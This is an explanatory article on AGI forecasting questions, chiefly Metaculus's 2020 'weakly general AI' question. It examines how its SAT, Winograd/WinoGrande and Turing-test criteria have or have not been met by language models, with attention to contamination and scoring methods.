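# AGI forecasting questions whose test criteria AI systems met before most people called them AGI

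## What is an operationalized AGI question?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. There is no generally accepted definition more exact than that, so two people who expect the same machines can name different years for the arrival of AGI. An operationalized AGI question is a forecasting question that replaces the vague event with conditions somebody can check, such as a score on an exam. Forecasters predict when an AI system will first meet these conditions, called resolution criteria. Resolving a question means officially settling it.

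The best-known examples are two questions from 2020 on the website Metaculus. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the company's AGI forecast among its most-cited questions.

### How forecasting platforms arrive at a number

A forecasting platform collects many people's predictions, combines them into one forecast, and scores them for accuracy. Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started, does not involve betting. For a yes-or-no question, each user states a probability. When the answer is a date, the user moves sliders to draw a probability curve that is highest around the dates that seem most likely. Once the outcome is clear, the site's administrators resolve the question, and each forecaster receives a score that rewards accurate and honest probabilities.

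The number that newspapers quote is the community prediction, which gives more weight to recent predictions. Metaculus keeps only each user's latest prediction, orders these from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. For a date question, it merges the weighted curves into one and reports the median, the date before which half of the combined probability lies. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, about the number on each of the AGI questions, the newest sixty or so carry half of the total weight by this formula. A few dozen active users can therefore shift the median while more than 1,700 others do nothing. Metaculus wants the number to follow real changes of opinion without overreacting to outliers, and the formula does roughly that. The site also withdraws old predictions, by default after a tenth of a question's lifetime, but this has little effect on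 the AGI questions, which stay open until about the year 2200. A tenth of their lifetime is about eighteen years.

The range of a community prediction matters more than its median date. In 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the easier of its two AGI questions, though the exact day is an artefact of the calculation. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

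Metaculus's community prediction has a good record. Metaculus reports that events its community rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and that the community prediction scored in the 99.5th percentile of a large forecasting contest in 2023. But this record comes from questions that have resolved, many of them within a year or so. It is weaker evidence about an AGI question, which will resolve only once, on criteria whose link to AGI is disputed. The community prediction also leaves out bots by default. Excluding them loses more information than it used to, since Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

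In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a contract's price can be read as the probability of the event. In an example from Manifold, a prediction market site, a contract costs 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, so a buyer gains ten cents per share on average. Buyers who notice this push the price up until the gain disappears. Traders on Manifold use play money called mana, which they cannot exchange for cash.

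Kalshi and Polymarket take real money. Kalshi is an exchange that a US federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, licenses and supervises, as the company explains in *How are prediction markets regulated?* The legal position is still in dispute. By late June 2026 the commission had sued nine states to stop them from regulating such markets themselves, according to CBS News' *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?*

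In 2023, Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, rejected the usual argument for betting money on forecasts, which is that people think harder when they can lose something. She cited research in which forecasting platforms did better than markets, and warned that large enough rewards tempt traders to manipulate an outcome instead of predicting it. Dempsey had an obvious interest because she ran a forecasting platform, but her warning still has some force for AGI questions, where a company's own announcement can decide a bet.

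For a vague event, the more important difference between the platforms is who decides the outcome. On Metaculus the administrators decide, except for a few especially important questions, which they hand to a named person or panel. Kalshi settles its own contracts under rules it fixes in advance, according to Built In's *What Is Kalshi*. On Polymarket anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. If someone also disputes a second proposal, holders of a crypto token vote on the outcome. On Manifold, whoever creates a market settles it using their own judgement, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases.

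### Why AGI needs written criteria

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report* every autumn, with predictions for the coming year that he later grades himself. In October 2026 he counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He counted a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them were met. He then made nine new predictions, the last of which was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that Benaich gave no definition for this one. If by late 2027 some system can do most office work but still needs a person to check it, Benaich could count the prediction as right and a critic could count it as wrong without either making a mistake.

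Metaculus tells question writers to avoid questions that are hard to settle. Its example of a poor question is "When will the United States collapse?", and it suggests asking for the country's score in a named annual index of political freedom instead. The replacement is easy to settle, but it is a different question. A collapse would presumably lower the score, but the score could also fall a long way without anything that people would call a collapse. The index is a proxy, something measurable that a question writer uses in place of what they want to know. Every operationalized AGI question relies on one or more proxies.

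Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, and their wording binds everyone once a question is open. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, so administrators follow a reasonable reading of the text and ignore the background notes wherever the two conflict. They mark a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened. Since April 2023 they have also been able to annul a question if the facts are clear but the question itself is unclear.

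Without explicit criteria, a question about AGI would run into the same problem as a Metaculus question that asked when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition". Researchers turned out to use that word differently depending on the fusion method and on what they counted as energy going in and coming out, so Metaculus had to close the question without an answer. Physicists at least agree that ignition concerns an energy balance, whereas AI specialists don't share even that basic an understanding of AGI, which the software researcher Andy Matuschak calls "an essentially ambiguous term".

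Sticking to the text also has a drawback, because a forecaster who expects the event but misses a clause loses to one who read the clause. Alexander complains that this keeps happening on prediction markets and Metaculus.

### Tests that any graduate could pass

Anthony Aguirre (2020) posted the first of the two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the early wording, including his reasons for asking. He wrote that machines had learned to recognize images and speech, to translate and even to drive, but that each system did one thing and none had general intelligence. Experts disagreed about when such a system would arrive. In one survey that he cited, half of AI researchers gave at least even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while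 a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. Aguirre hoped that Metaculus users could narrow this range. He defined a weakly general system as one that passes four tests (a conversation, a set of commonsense puzzles, the SAT mathematics exam and an old Atari game), all "easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

The four tests cover easy things because excellence at something hard was a poor sign of generality. By 2020 programs had long since beaten the best people at chess, and more recently at Go, but they could do nothing else. No machine had the ordinary competence that a student brings to an unfamiliar task, and no system of the time could pass all four tests.

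The choice also rested on the assumption that human abilities usually occur together. A student who scores 600 on SAT mathematics, which was the 75th percentile in 2016, can almost always hold a conversation and learn a video game in an afternoon. The score is therefore good evidence of many abilities the exam doesn't test. Whether it is equally good evidence about a machine depends on how the machine achieved it. A program trained on an enormous number of worked exam problems might score 600 and have few of the other abilities.

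Aguirre seems to have anticipated that a system might pass the tests by shortcuts. He allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. He also required a single "unified" system, able for example to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so that four specialized programs wired together would not qualify. These rules block the crude shortcuts, but a system that satisfies them may still lack the wider competence that the tests are meant to indicate.

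Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed on 23 August 2020. Its criteria are harder to meet, requiring tasks that "at least some humans" can complete, including answering expert-level exam questions and assembling a model car. A play-money market of the same name on Manifold copies these criteria and settles the same way.

### Easy to settle, or close to the meaning

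Two imaginary criteria show that a question writer may have to choose between asking what people want to know and asking something easy to settle. A question that resolves when most experts agree that AGI exists is close to what people want to know. But somebody must decide who counts as an expert, survey them, and choose the wording of the survey, and the experts will answer by their own definitions. They may also tighten those definitions as machines improve, in which case the date would depend on the experts as much as on the machines. If the question instead resolves when a system scores 600 on SAT mathematics, anyone with the paper and an answer key can settle it in an hour, but people will still disagree about whether the system is generally intelligent.

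A writer can combine several tests in one question, as Aguirre and Barnett did. Each added test makes it less likely that a narrow trick will satisfy them all, but a single unmet test, however marginal, keeps the question open after AI systems have passed the others.

Real-money markets have mostly bet on public statements instead. Kalshi's rule, which the crypto wallet Solflare reproduces under *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, depends on whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announces that it has attained AGI. This criterion is easy to check, and it even includes the term AGI. But it measures a company's decision to make an announcement, and a company may have commercial or legal reasons to speak early or keep quiet.

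The resulting odds can mislead anyone who reads only the headline. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold traders thought AGI was about equally likely to come before or after 2036. These figures don't contradict each other, because the traders were betting on different events.

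Manifold's founders took the opposite approach. *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold* compares platforms that insist on objective criteria to the drunk who searches under the streetlight because that is where he can see. On Manifold, the creator of a market judges the outcome. This lets a question stay close to its meaning, but it makes every bet depend on one person's opinion.

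Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets people bet on whether a system could pass every test in Barnett's question and still fall short of AGI. It will resolve "no" if, once a system has settled Barnett's question, the market's creator feels comfortable calling that system AGI. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but with only seven of them, the figure is weak evidence.

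Over the next few years, that worry began to come true. Language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, met or came close to most of the criteria in Aguirre's question and a good part of Barnett's, but few people announced that AGI had arrived. Matuschak was an exception, though he hedged by calling OpenAI's GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". OpenAI made no such claim when it released GPT-4's successor, GPT-5, and a Metaculus question on whether it would do so within thirty days resolved "no". Both of the 2020 questions were still open in 2026, with median dates in 2027 and 2030, and most observers still did not think AGI had arrived.

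## What did the "weakly general AI" question ask for?

Aguirre's question is hard to settle because a single system has to meet all four conditions, each of which is stricter than its usual one-line summary. Our World in Data republished his full wording in 2023.

### The four tests

The system must "reliably" pass a Turing test "of the type that would win" a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for chatbots. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an online post from May 2023, describes the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, every judge questioned one chatbot and one person by instant message for 25 minutes. A chatbot that fooled two of the four judges would have won silver.

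The word "reliably" fits this format badly. Even if the judges could not tell a chatbot from a person and had to guess, the chatbot would fool fewer than two of the four, and so lose, in an average of five contests out of sixteen. Aguirre did not specify how many contests a system must enter or win.

He was prudent to write "of the type", because the Loebner Prize contest ended after 2019. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) required the prize itself to be awarded, and administrators resolved it as ambiguous in March 2025.

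The commonsense test uses Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun whose referent can't be determined from grammar alone. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Aguirre required 90% on a "robust version" of this test, such as WinoGrande, a larger data set on which people score at least 90%. Since each problem has two possible answers, guessing yields 50% on average. A system that solved four problems out of five and guessed the rest would average 90%.

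For the exam, the system had to reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the entire mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020. It had to work only from images of the pages, reading graphs and geometric figures as well as words. Aguirre allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, along with any other mathematics problems that were "arguably distinct" from the SAT.

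The game is *Montezuma's Revenge*, released in 1984, in which the player searches an underground maze for keys and treasure. The system must learn it from the screen image, using the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. A program may run the game faster than a person could, as long as the total is under 100 hours at normal speed. No other test limits how long a system may take to learn.

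### What "unified" rules out

A unified system should be able to explain its answers, and to report its progress and identify objects while it plays a game. Aguirre added that he wanted "a single system applicable to many problems", not a further test of introspection. This excludes specialized programs wired together.

The clause is less clear about a single neural network trained on the four tests. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) cited AGI forecasts to support an urgent global pause in AI development. A commenter, fergusq, replied that the Metaculus criteria did not imply generality. Someone could fine-tune an existing model such as GPT-5, meaning train it further on a narrow set of examples, to solve SAT problems and Winograd schemas and to play the game. The result would be one network without separable parts, and it could comment on its own play. It might be no better at anything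 else, and fergusq thought it would probably get worse at dissimilar tasks.

Colbourn answered that the four tests were so different because they were meant to require a system general enough to do many other things. He quoted Aguirre's phrase "many problems" in support. He later accepted the objection, but added that nobody seemed to be building such a system.

fergusq is right about the wording. Aguirre restricted training on SAT exams but not on the other tests, and a fine-tuned GPT-5 would still be applicable to many problems. But fine-tuning would be the sort of shortcut that the clause was presumably meant to prevent. fergusq also pointed out that if forecasters interpret the clause differently, their combined forecast mixes answers to different questions.

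A model would probably need some special preparation to pass all the tests. Matuschak was "pretty confident" that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could pass every test except the game, for which he thought the model was too slow. In the conversation test, a chatbot that knows the exact population of Norway gives itself away. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* predicts that an off-the-shelf model would fail for this reason, and that fine-tuning or careful instructions could fix the problem. But Aguirre's wording doesn't make clear whether a version of a model that imitates a person and another version that plays the game would count as one system.

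### How the question can resolve

The title Anthony Aguirre gave the question is about when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the existence of a capable system is not enough. The question normally resolves when someone directly demonstrates that a system meets the criteria, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can. A developer therefore need not run all four tests in public, and the resolution may rest on claims that outsiders cannot check, such as how many SAT exams were in the training data.

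If people dispute whether a system qualifies, Aguirre and two AI experts whom he chooses "in good faith" decide by majority vote. Barnett's harder question, which Manifold copies, lets a committee of the same make-up decide even if there is no dispute.

The resolution date is the day a publicly available talk, press release, paper or other report first described the system and its capabilities. If a company describes a qualifying system in March and the experts rule in November, the question resolves as of March. The rule is harder to apply if the company announces the model in March but doesn't show it playing the game until September. The phrase "and its capabilities" points to September, though someone could argue for March because the model could already play the game then.

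If a laboratory could pass all four tests but saw no reason to spend money on an old video game, the question would stay open. A forecast of the resolution date is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will attempt the tests.

### The slowest test sets the date

One system must pass every test, so the question can't resolve before that system passes its last one. If a system passes the commonsense test in 2021, the exam in 2023, the conversation test in 2025 and the game in 2031, the answer is 2031. It would still be 2031 if the system had passed the first three tests two years sooner.

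Forecasters don't know these dates in advance, so their estimates change when a system passes one of the easier tests, but often not by much. The invented probabilities below assume that progress on the game is independent of progress on the other tests, so the last column is the product of the two before it.

| By the end of | Conversation, commonsense and exam passed | Game passed | All four passed |
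|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 55% | 20% | 11% |
| 2028 | 75% | 35% | 26% |
| 2030 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 2032 | 95% | 65% | 62% |

If the probability rises evenly between these dates, the median date for passing all four tests is about August 2031. If a system passes the conversation, commonsense and exam tests at once, only the game remains. Its median is the end of 2030, so the forecast becomes seven months earlier. If instead a new method makes the forecast for the game two years earlier while expectations for the other tests stay the same, the median for passing all four moves to about March 2030, seventeen months earlier.

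Treating the four tests as independent is a simplification. If AI systems tend to gain all four abilities together, the chance of passing every test is closer to the chance of passing the game, and success on the other tests changes the forecast even less. But early success on those tests may be evidence that AI is advancing faster in general, in which case forecasters could reasonably expect AI to pass the game sooner too. In an example like this one, a large shift after an exam result would have to be based mostly on that inference about general progress.

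The date can be later still if different systems pass different tests. Suppose that a specialized program learns the game in 2021 and a language model has passed everything else by 2025, but no language model learns the game until 2031. By 2025 some machine has passed each test, yet the question resolves only in 2031. If *t*(*s*, *i*) is the date on which system *s* passes test *i*, the question's date is

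min over *s* of [max over *i* of *t*(*s*, *i*)],

the earliest date by which any one system has passed every test. A list of the first machine to pass each test gives

max over *i* of [min over *s* of *t*(*s*, *i*)],

which is never later than the question's date and may be years earlier.

The same distinction arises outside forecasting. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both suggested that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also just disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Even so, its table of proposed tests gives "Prior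 GPT evidence" as Astra's entry for Turing's conversation test. It is often reasonable to infer that a newer model can do what an older one did, but the older model's results don't demonstrate it.

### Mollick's tally

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, posted a tally of the four criteria on X in February 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he counted all but the Atari game as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with a weak Turing test equivalent to the Loebner Prize, GPT-3 with the Winograd Schema Challenge and GPT-4 with 75% on the SAT.

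Mollick's tally lists three models, but Aguirre required one. GPT-3 could not have met the other criteria, because it took only text as input and could not see an exam page or a game screen. But GPT-4.5 came later and was more capable than GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it could very probably have repeated their results, and Mollick could have listed it in place of the other two.

The shorthand also leaves out conditions. Aguirre required a robust version of the Winograd test, not just the original. The tally lists a score of 75% on the SAT, a share of the available marks, but the question required the 75th percentile, a rank among students. The tally also omits the page images and the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Calling GPT-4.5's conversation test equivalent to the Loebner Prize assumes it was as demanding as long questioning by judges trying to expose the machine. A reader who applies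 the full wording may therefore doubt that AI systems have met even the criteria Mollick marked as met.

In the comments on Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, traders had already disagreed about which criteria AI systems still had to meet. One wrote that only the Turing test and unification remained, and another objected that no system had solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required degree. Victor Li, who created the market, had set a looser standard, requiring only that most industry experts agree that weak AGI had arrived. Li expected weak AGI by the deadline but bet on "no", doubting that the experts would recognize it.

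Mollick repeated the tally in March 2026. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he also said Metaculus forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. The forecast could have moved later even if three criteria had been met. If forecasters had always expected systems to pass those tests first, the passes would have made the median only slightly earlier, and a longer expected wait for the game could have more than offset that change.

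## Were the exam and commonsense criteria met?

Mollick counted both criteria as met, the SAT by GPT-4 and the commonsense test by GPT-3. The published scores support him on the SAT, but not on every condition Aguirre set for it. GPT-3 fell short on the commonsense test, and the case that later models passed is less clear-cut than his count suggests.

### SAT mathematics

Aguirre's threshold was the 75th percentile, which was a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 700 for GPT-4, at about the 89th percentile. GPT-3.5, the model before it, narrowly missed the threshold with a score of 590, at about the 70th percentile.

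OpenAI put worked solutions to similar questions in the prompt, and GPT-4 wrote out an explanation before it chose an answer. The company refined this procedure on one exam, then gave GPT-4 a different exam once to get the score. Aguirre's wording does not rule out any of these steps.

The wording requires the system to work from images of the exam pages, and GPT-4 did not do that. OpenAI supplied the questions as text and inserted a picture where a question came with a figure. When OpenAI tested it without vision, putting a meaningless filename in place of each picture, GPT-4 scored 690, so seeing the figures added about ten points, a tenth of its margin over the threshold. These tests don't show how many questions GPT-4 would have missed by misreading a fraction or an exponent on a scanned page, though it could have missed many and still passed.

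Aguirre also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. OpenAI did not disclose what it trained GPT-4 on, but it did check whether test questions or close copies of them appeared in the training data. It searched the data for three random 50-character strings from each question and found matches for four of the 58 SAT questions. GPT-4 answered all four correctly, along with 47 of the other 54, so leaving out the four matches lowers its share of correct answers from 87.9% to 87.0% and its scaled score from 710 to 700. OpenAI reported the 700.

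This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not pass by remembering that paper, although the search would miss a reworded question. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 had seen other SAT papers. Practice exams are all over the internet, and a model trained on a large part of the public web has very probably seen more than ten. So GPT-4 probably broke the limit, which Metaculus later removed.

Later results add little. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, answered 47 of 54 questions (87%) correctly on a practice test in the SAT's newer two-part format. The paper compares this with 87.5% for GPT-4 and 73.75% for GPT-3.5, but those two figures are OpenAI's scaled scores divided by 800, not shares of questions answered correctly. The comparison with GPT-4 still holds only because GPT-4's share of correct answers happened to be about 88%.

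*GPT takes the SAT* (2024) reports that GPT-4, tested on SAT exams going back to 2008, did better on the more recent ones, and interprets this as a sign that the exam became easier. The same pattern could arise if recent exams were more common than old ones in GPT-4's training data. Even if the exam became easier, that would give a machine only limited help in meeting Aguirre's threshold, because the threshold is a rank among students who took the same exam.

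AI systems have since done well on math exams much harder than the SAT. The *GPT-5* page in Epoch AI's model database lists a best score of 100% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-5 itself scored 91% in 2025. According to *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. A year earlier, the best models had failed to solve that year's hardest problem.

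The Olympiad result also helps answer the concern about contamination, because the organisers set new problems every year and no system could have been trained on the 2026 problems. Even if old SAT papers in its training data helped GPT-4, today's systems plainly have the mathematical ability that the criterion was meant to test. Reading the exam from scanned pages remains untested, and an AI company gains nothing by publishing an SAT score now.

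### Why a pronoun seemed to require understanding

The commonsense criterion has a more complicated history, detailed in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create or solve the challenge. The challenge is named after a pair of sentences in computer scientist Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader takes "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators.

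A reader presumably chooses correctly by knowing that fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit, and that people who advocate violence are likely to be refused one. In 2010 Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed a test made up of such pairs. He thought it would be harder to game than a Turing test and much easier to mark.

Levesque's rules were meant to exclude shortcuts to the answer. They disallow a pair about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also disallow a pair about a racecar and a school bus in which one of them is going "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. The test also used only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picked the nearest noun, for example, would be right for one sentence of every pair and wrong for the other, so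 it would average 50%.

The Winograd Schema Challenge looked very hard for some years. At its only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. In May 2019 a large language model reached 72.5% on the standard collection of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

Aguirre posted his question two months later, so a machine had already passed the 90% mark on the original test when the question opened. Without the words "robust version", the commonsense criterion would have been met on the question's first day.

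Kocijan and colleagues give several reasons why the original test was not robust. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word associations alone point to the answer. In one of these, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so a program can answer correctly by counting words in enough text, without understanding what happened. Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models did significantly worse after researchers tightened the scoring and corrected for such giveaways.

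The deeper mistake, in their view, was to assume that a machine must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to because people do. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and would not address the problem of understanding. Another researcher guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

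### How WinoGrande removed the giveaways

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to repair the test in *WinoGrande* by making it much larger and then deleting the items that a machine could answer from surface patterns. Online workers wrote the sentences in pairs and had to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, to keep the topics varied. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 of 77,000 passed.

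WinoGrande describes a filter, called AfLite, for finding traces that people may leave without noticing when they write thousands of such sentences. RoBERTa, a language model, first turned each question into a list of numbers that represents its content. The filter then repeated the following steps.

1. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to predict the correct answer from the numbers alone.
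2. They tested each classifier on the questions it had not been trained on, and gave every question a score equal to the share of these classifiers that answered it correctly.
3. They deleted up to 500 of the questions with the highest scores, as long as the score was at least 75%.

The filtering stopped when a round found fewer than 500 such questions. Each classifier only adds up weighted numbers, so if most of the 64 answer a question correctly, the wording probably gives the answer away. One deleted pair was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting, or dull. The positive word goes with the toy he loved, and the same pattern gives away the answer in many other sentences. In a pair that survived, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time, or more time, to get ready for school. Neither "less" nor "more" is positive,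 so the reader has to compare the two times.

The filter left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 form the test set. People scored 94%. The best model available scored 79.1%, even after training on about 41,000 WinoGrande problems, though the same model had scored 90.1% on the original 273 problems.

WinoGrande's filter often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other, and Kocijan and colleagues counted 56% of the remaining questions as having no partner. In Levesque's pairs, a crude clue had to be wrong half of the time, but unpaired questions lack that protection. They also found questions that contain their own answer, such as one about a waiter who could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, where the solver must choose whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

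### The scores on each test

Reports that a model has "passed Winograd" often do not distinguish the 273 original sentences from WinoGrande. Of the two, only WinoGrande is an example of the robust version that Aguirre asked for. The table's score for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, comes from *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). "Fine-tuned" marks systems that received extra training on problems of this kind.

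| Who or what | Original test | WinoGrande | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| People | 92.1% (on 143 items) | 94.0% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned, 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| T5, fine-tuned, 2021 | not reported | 91.3% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | not reported | 81.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4, 2023 | not reported | 87.5% | OpenAI |
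| Gemma 2 (largest version), 2024 | not reported | 83.7% | Gevers and colleagues |

GPT-3, the model that Mollick credited, scored below 90% on both tests and missed that threshold by 12 points on WinoGrande. T5, a language model from Google, passed the WinoGrande threshold in 2021, about a year after Aguirre posted his question, but its developers had trained it specifically on WinoGrande and other commonsense data sets. GPT-4, with only five examples in its prompt, came within 2.5 points of the threshold.

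Small differences between such scores mean little, because the result depends on how researchers test the model. Google reported 83.7% for Gemma 2, but Gevers and colleagues measured 66%. They filled the blank with each option in turn and counted the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable as the model's choice, rather than asking it to choose an answer. Aguirre did not specify a procedure, so a model could meet the criterion under one method and miss it by a wide margin under another.

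The threshold is also close to the score at which developers lose interest in a test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a common pattern in which scores on a new test level off at around 90% to 95%. People then call the test saturated, meaning that it no longer tells good systems apart, and developers move on to a harder one. A forecasting question that requires 90% on such a test may therefore stay unresolved because nobody is interested in publishing a high enough score.

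### Have the models seen the answers?

Contamination is a serious problem for the original test. Gevers and colleagues cite searches of two large public collections of training text, which found 58.2% of the original items in RedPajama and about 30% in The Pile. The items have appeared in papers and on web pages since 2011, so high scores in the 2020s may owe a good deal to memorization.

WinoGrande is much less contaminated. Its creators kept the test set's answers private, so a model trained on the test sentences would still not have seen the answers. OpenAI found about 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 WinoGrande items in GPT-4's training data. Gevers and colleagues searched for the 1,267 questions in the validation set, which is separate from the test set, has public answers, and is often used to report scores. They found none in The Pile and 22 in RedPajama, mostly because academic papers had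 quoted them. Models trained on RedPajama were not significantly better at these 22 questions than at the rest, but 22 questions are too few to reveal a small advantage.

They also paraphrased the sentences so that the blank came at the end, which should make no difference to anyone who understands them. Every model they tested did worse on the paraphrased validation set. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, dropped from 78% to 70%. On a sample of 100 sentences from the original test, it dropped from 88% to 66%. The original test had leaked, and a much larger drop there is what one would expect if memorization had inflated the score.

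The drop on WinoGrande is harder to interpret. Gevers and colleagues conclude that the benchmark overestimates the reasoning of language models, but they changed the scoring method along with the wording. For the reworded sentences, they compared the probabilities of the two options instead of the probabilities of the words that follow, which they suggest could explain the drop. They also tested only open models, none of which came near 90% on the original WinoGrande, so the experiment is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

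*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) provides a better check for memorization. A translator put the whole test set into Estonian by hand, replacing names and, where necessary, places, foods and plants. For example, cactuses in a desert became junipers on an island. The models tested, including commercial ones, did only slightly worse on this version than on the English original. If they had relied on memorized English sentences, their scores should have fallen much further.

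Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute the saturation of AI tests in general to better models and to the likely presence of test data in their training data. For the commonsense tests, the evidence suggests that memorization explains a substantial part of the scores on the original 273 sentences but little of the scores on WinoGrande.

### Are the answers right?

A model can also lose marks because the answer key is wrong. While translating the 1,767 test questions, Ojastu and colleagues found 89, or 5%, that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. They corrected these in the Estonian version, on which two people then scored 95% and 92%. One person marked 22 questions as undecidable and the other marked 106, but both marked only eight of the same questions, so many of the remaining doubts seem to depend on how each person read the question.

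The 5% of questions that are faulty could account for GPT-4 missing the 90% threshold by 2.5 points. If GPT-4 matched the key on none of them, its score on the sound questions would be about 92%. If it matched the key on half, its score would be about 89.5%, and if it matched on all of them, about 87%. The published score therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 scored above 90% on the sound questions.

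The original test has fewer errors in its answer key. Vendrow and colleagues examined 200 of its questions and found five badly written ones and no wrong answers in the key. They looked only at questions that at least one model had missed, so there may be more faulty ones. But they found that leading models of early 2025 still made real mistakes. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it" got full of ink. The answer is the coffee, but most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the pen. A model can make a few such mistakes and still score well above 90%, but they show that faulty questions cannot explain every remaining error.

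### How the criteria stand

The exam criterion is met on a lenient reading. GPT-4 beat the required score by 100 points in 2023, but it did not work from images of the exam pages, and its training data probably included more SAT exams than the criterion allows. Someone could test the image requirement by giving scanned pages to any leading 2026 model, and a failure would be very surprising.

The original test does not count toward the commonsense criterion because it is not robust. The fine-tuned T5 reached 90% on WinoGrande in 2021, which meets the criterion if a specialist counts. But T5, like GPT-3, takes only text as input, which rules it out for the exam and the game. Among these scores, no general-purpose model that could attempt all four tests reaches 90%, and GPT-4 comes closest. OpenAI used the raw pre-trained version of GPT-4 for WinoGrande and the version it had trained further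 with human feedback for the SAT, so the doubt about what counts as a single system arises here too.

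## Has a language model passed the conversation test the question meant?

Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test. In the best-known experiment, people who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The experiment was careful, and later ones have largely confirmed its result. But Aguirre asked for a test of the type used for the Loebner Prize's silver award, where the judges' job was to expose the machine.

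### What a silver medal took

The four finalists in 2018 qualified by answering 20 fixed questions with no follow-ups, which made weak answers easier to hide. In the final, each chatbot faced a total of 100 minutes of questioning. Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal, which went to the best entry regardless of quality, but it fell far short of fooling half the judges. No chatbot ever won silver. The 2019 contest dropped the judges, so Aguirre's phrase presumably refers to the earlier format.

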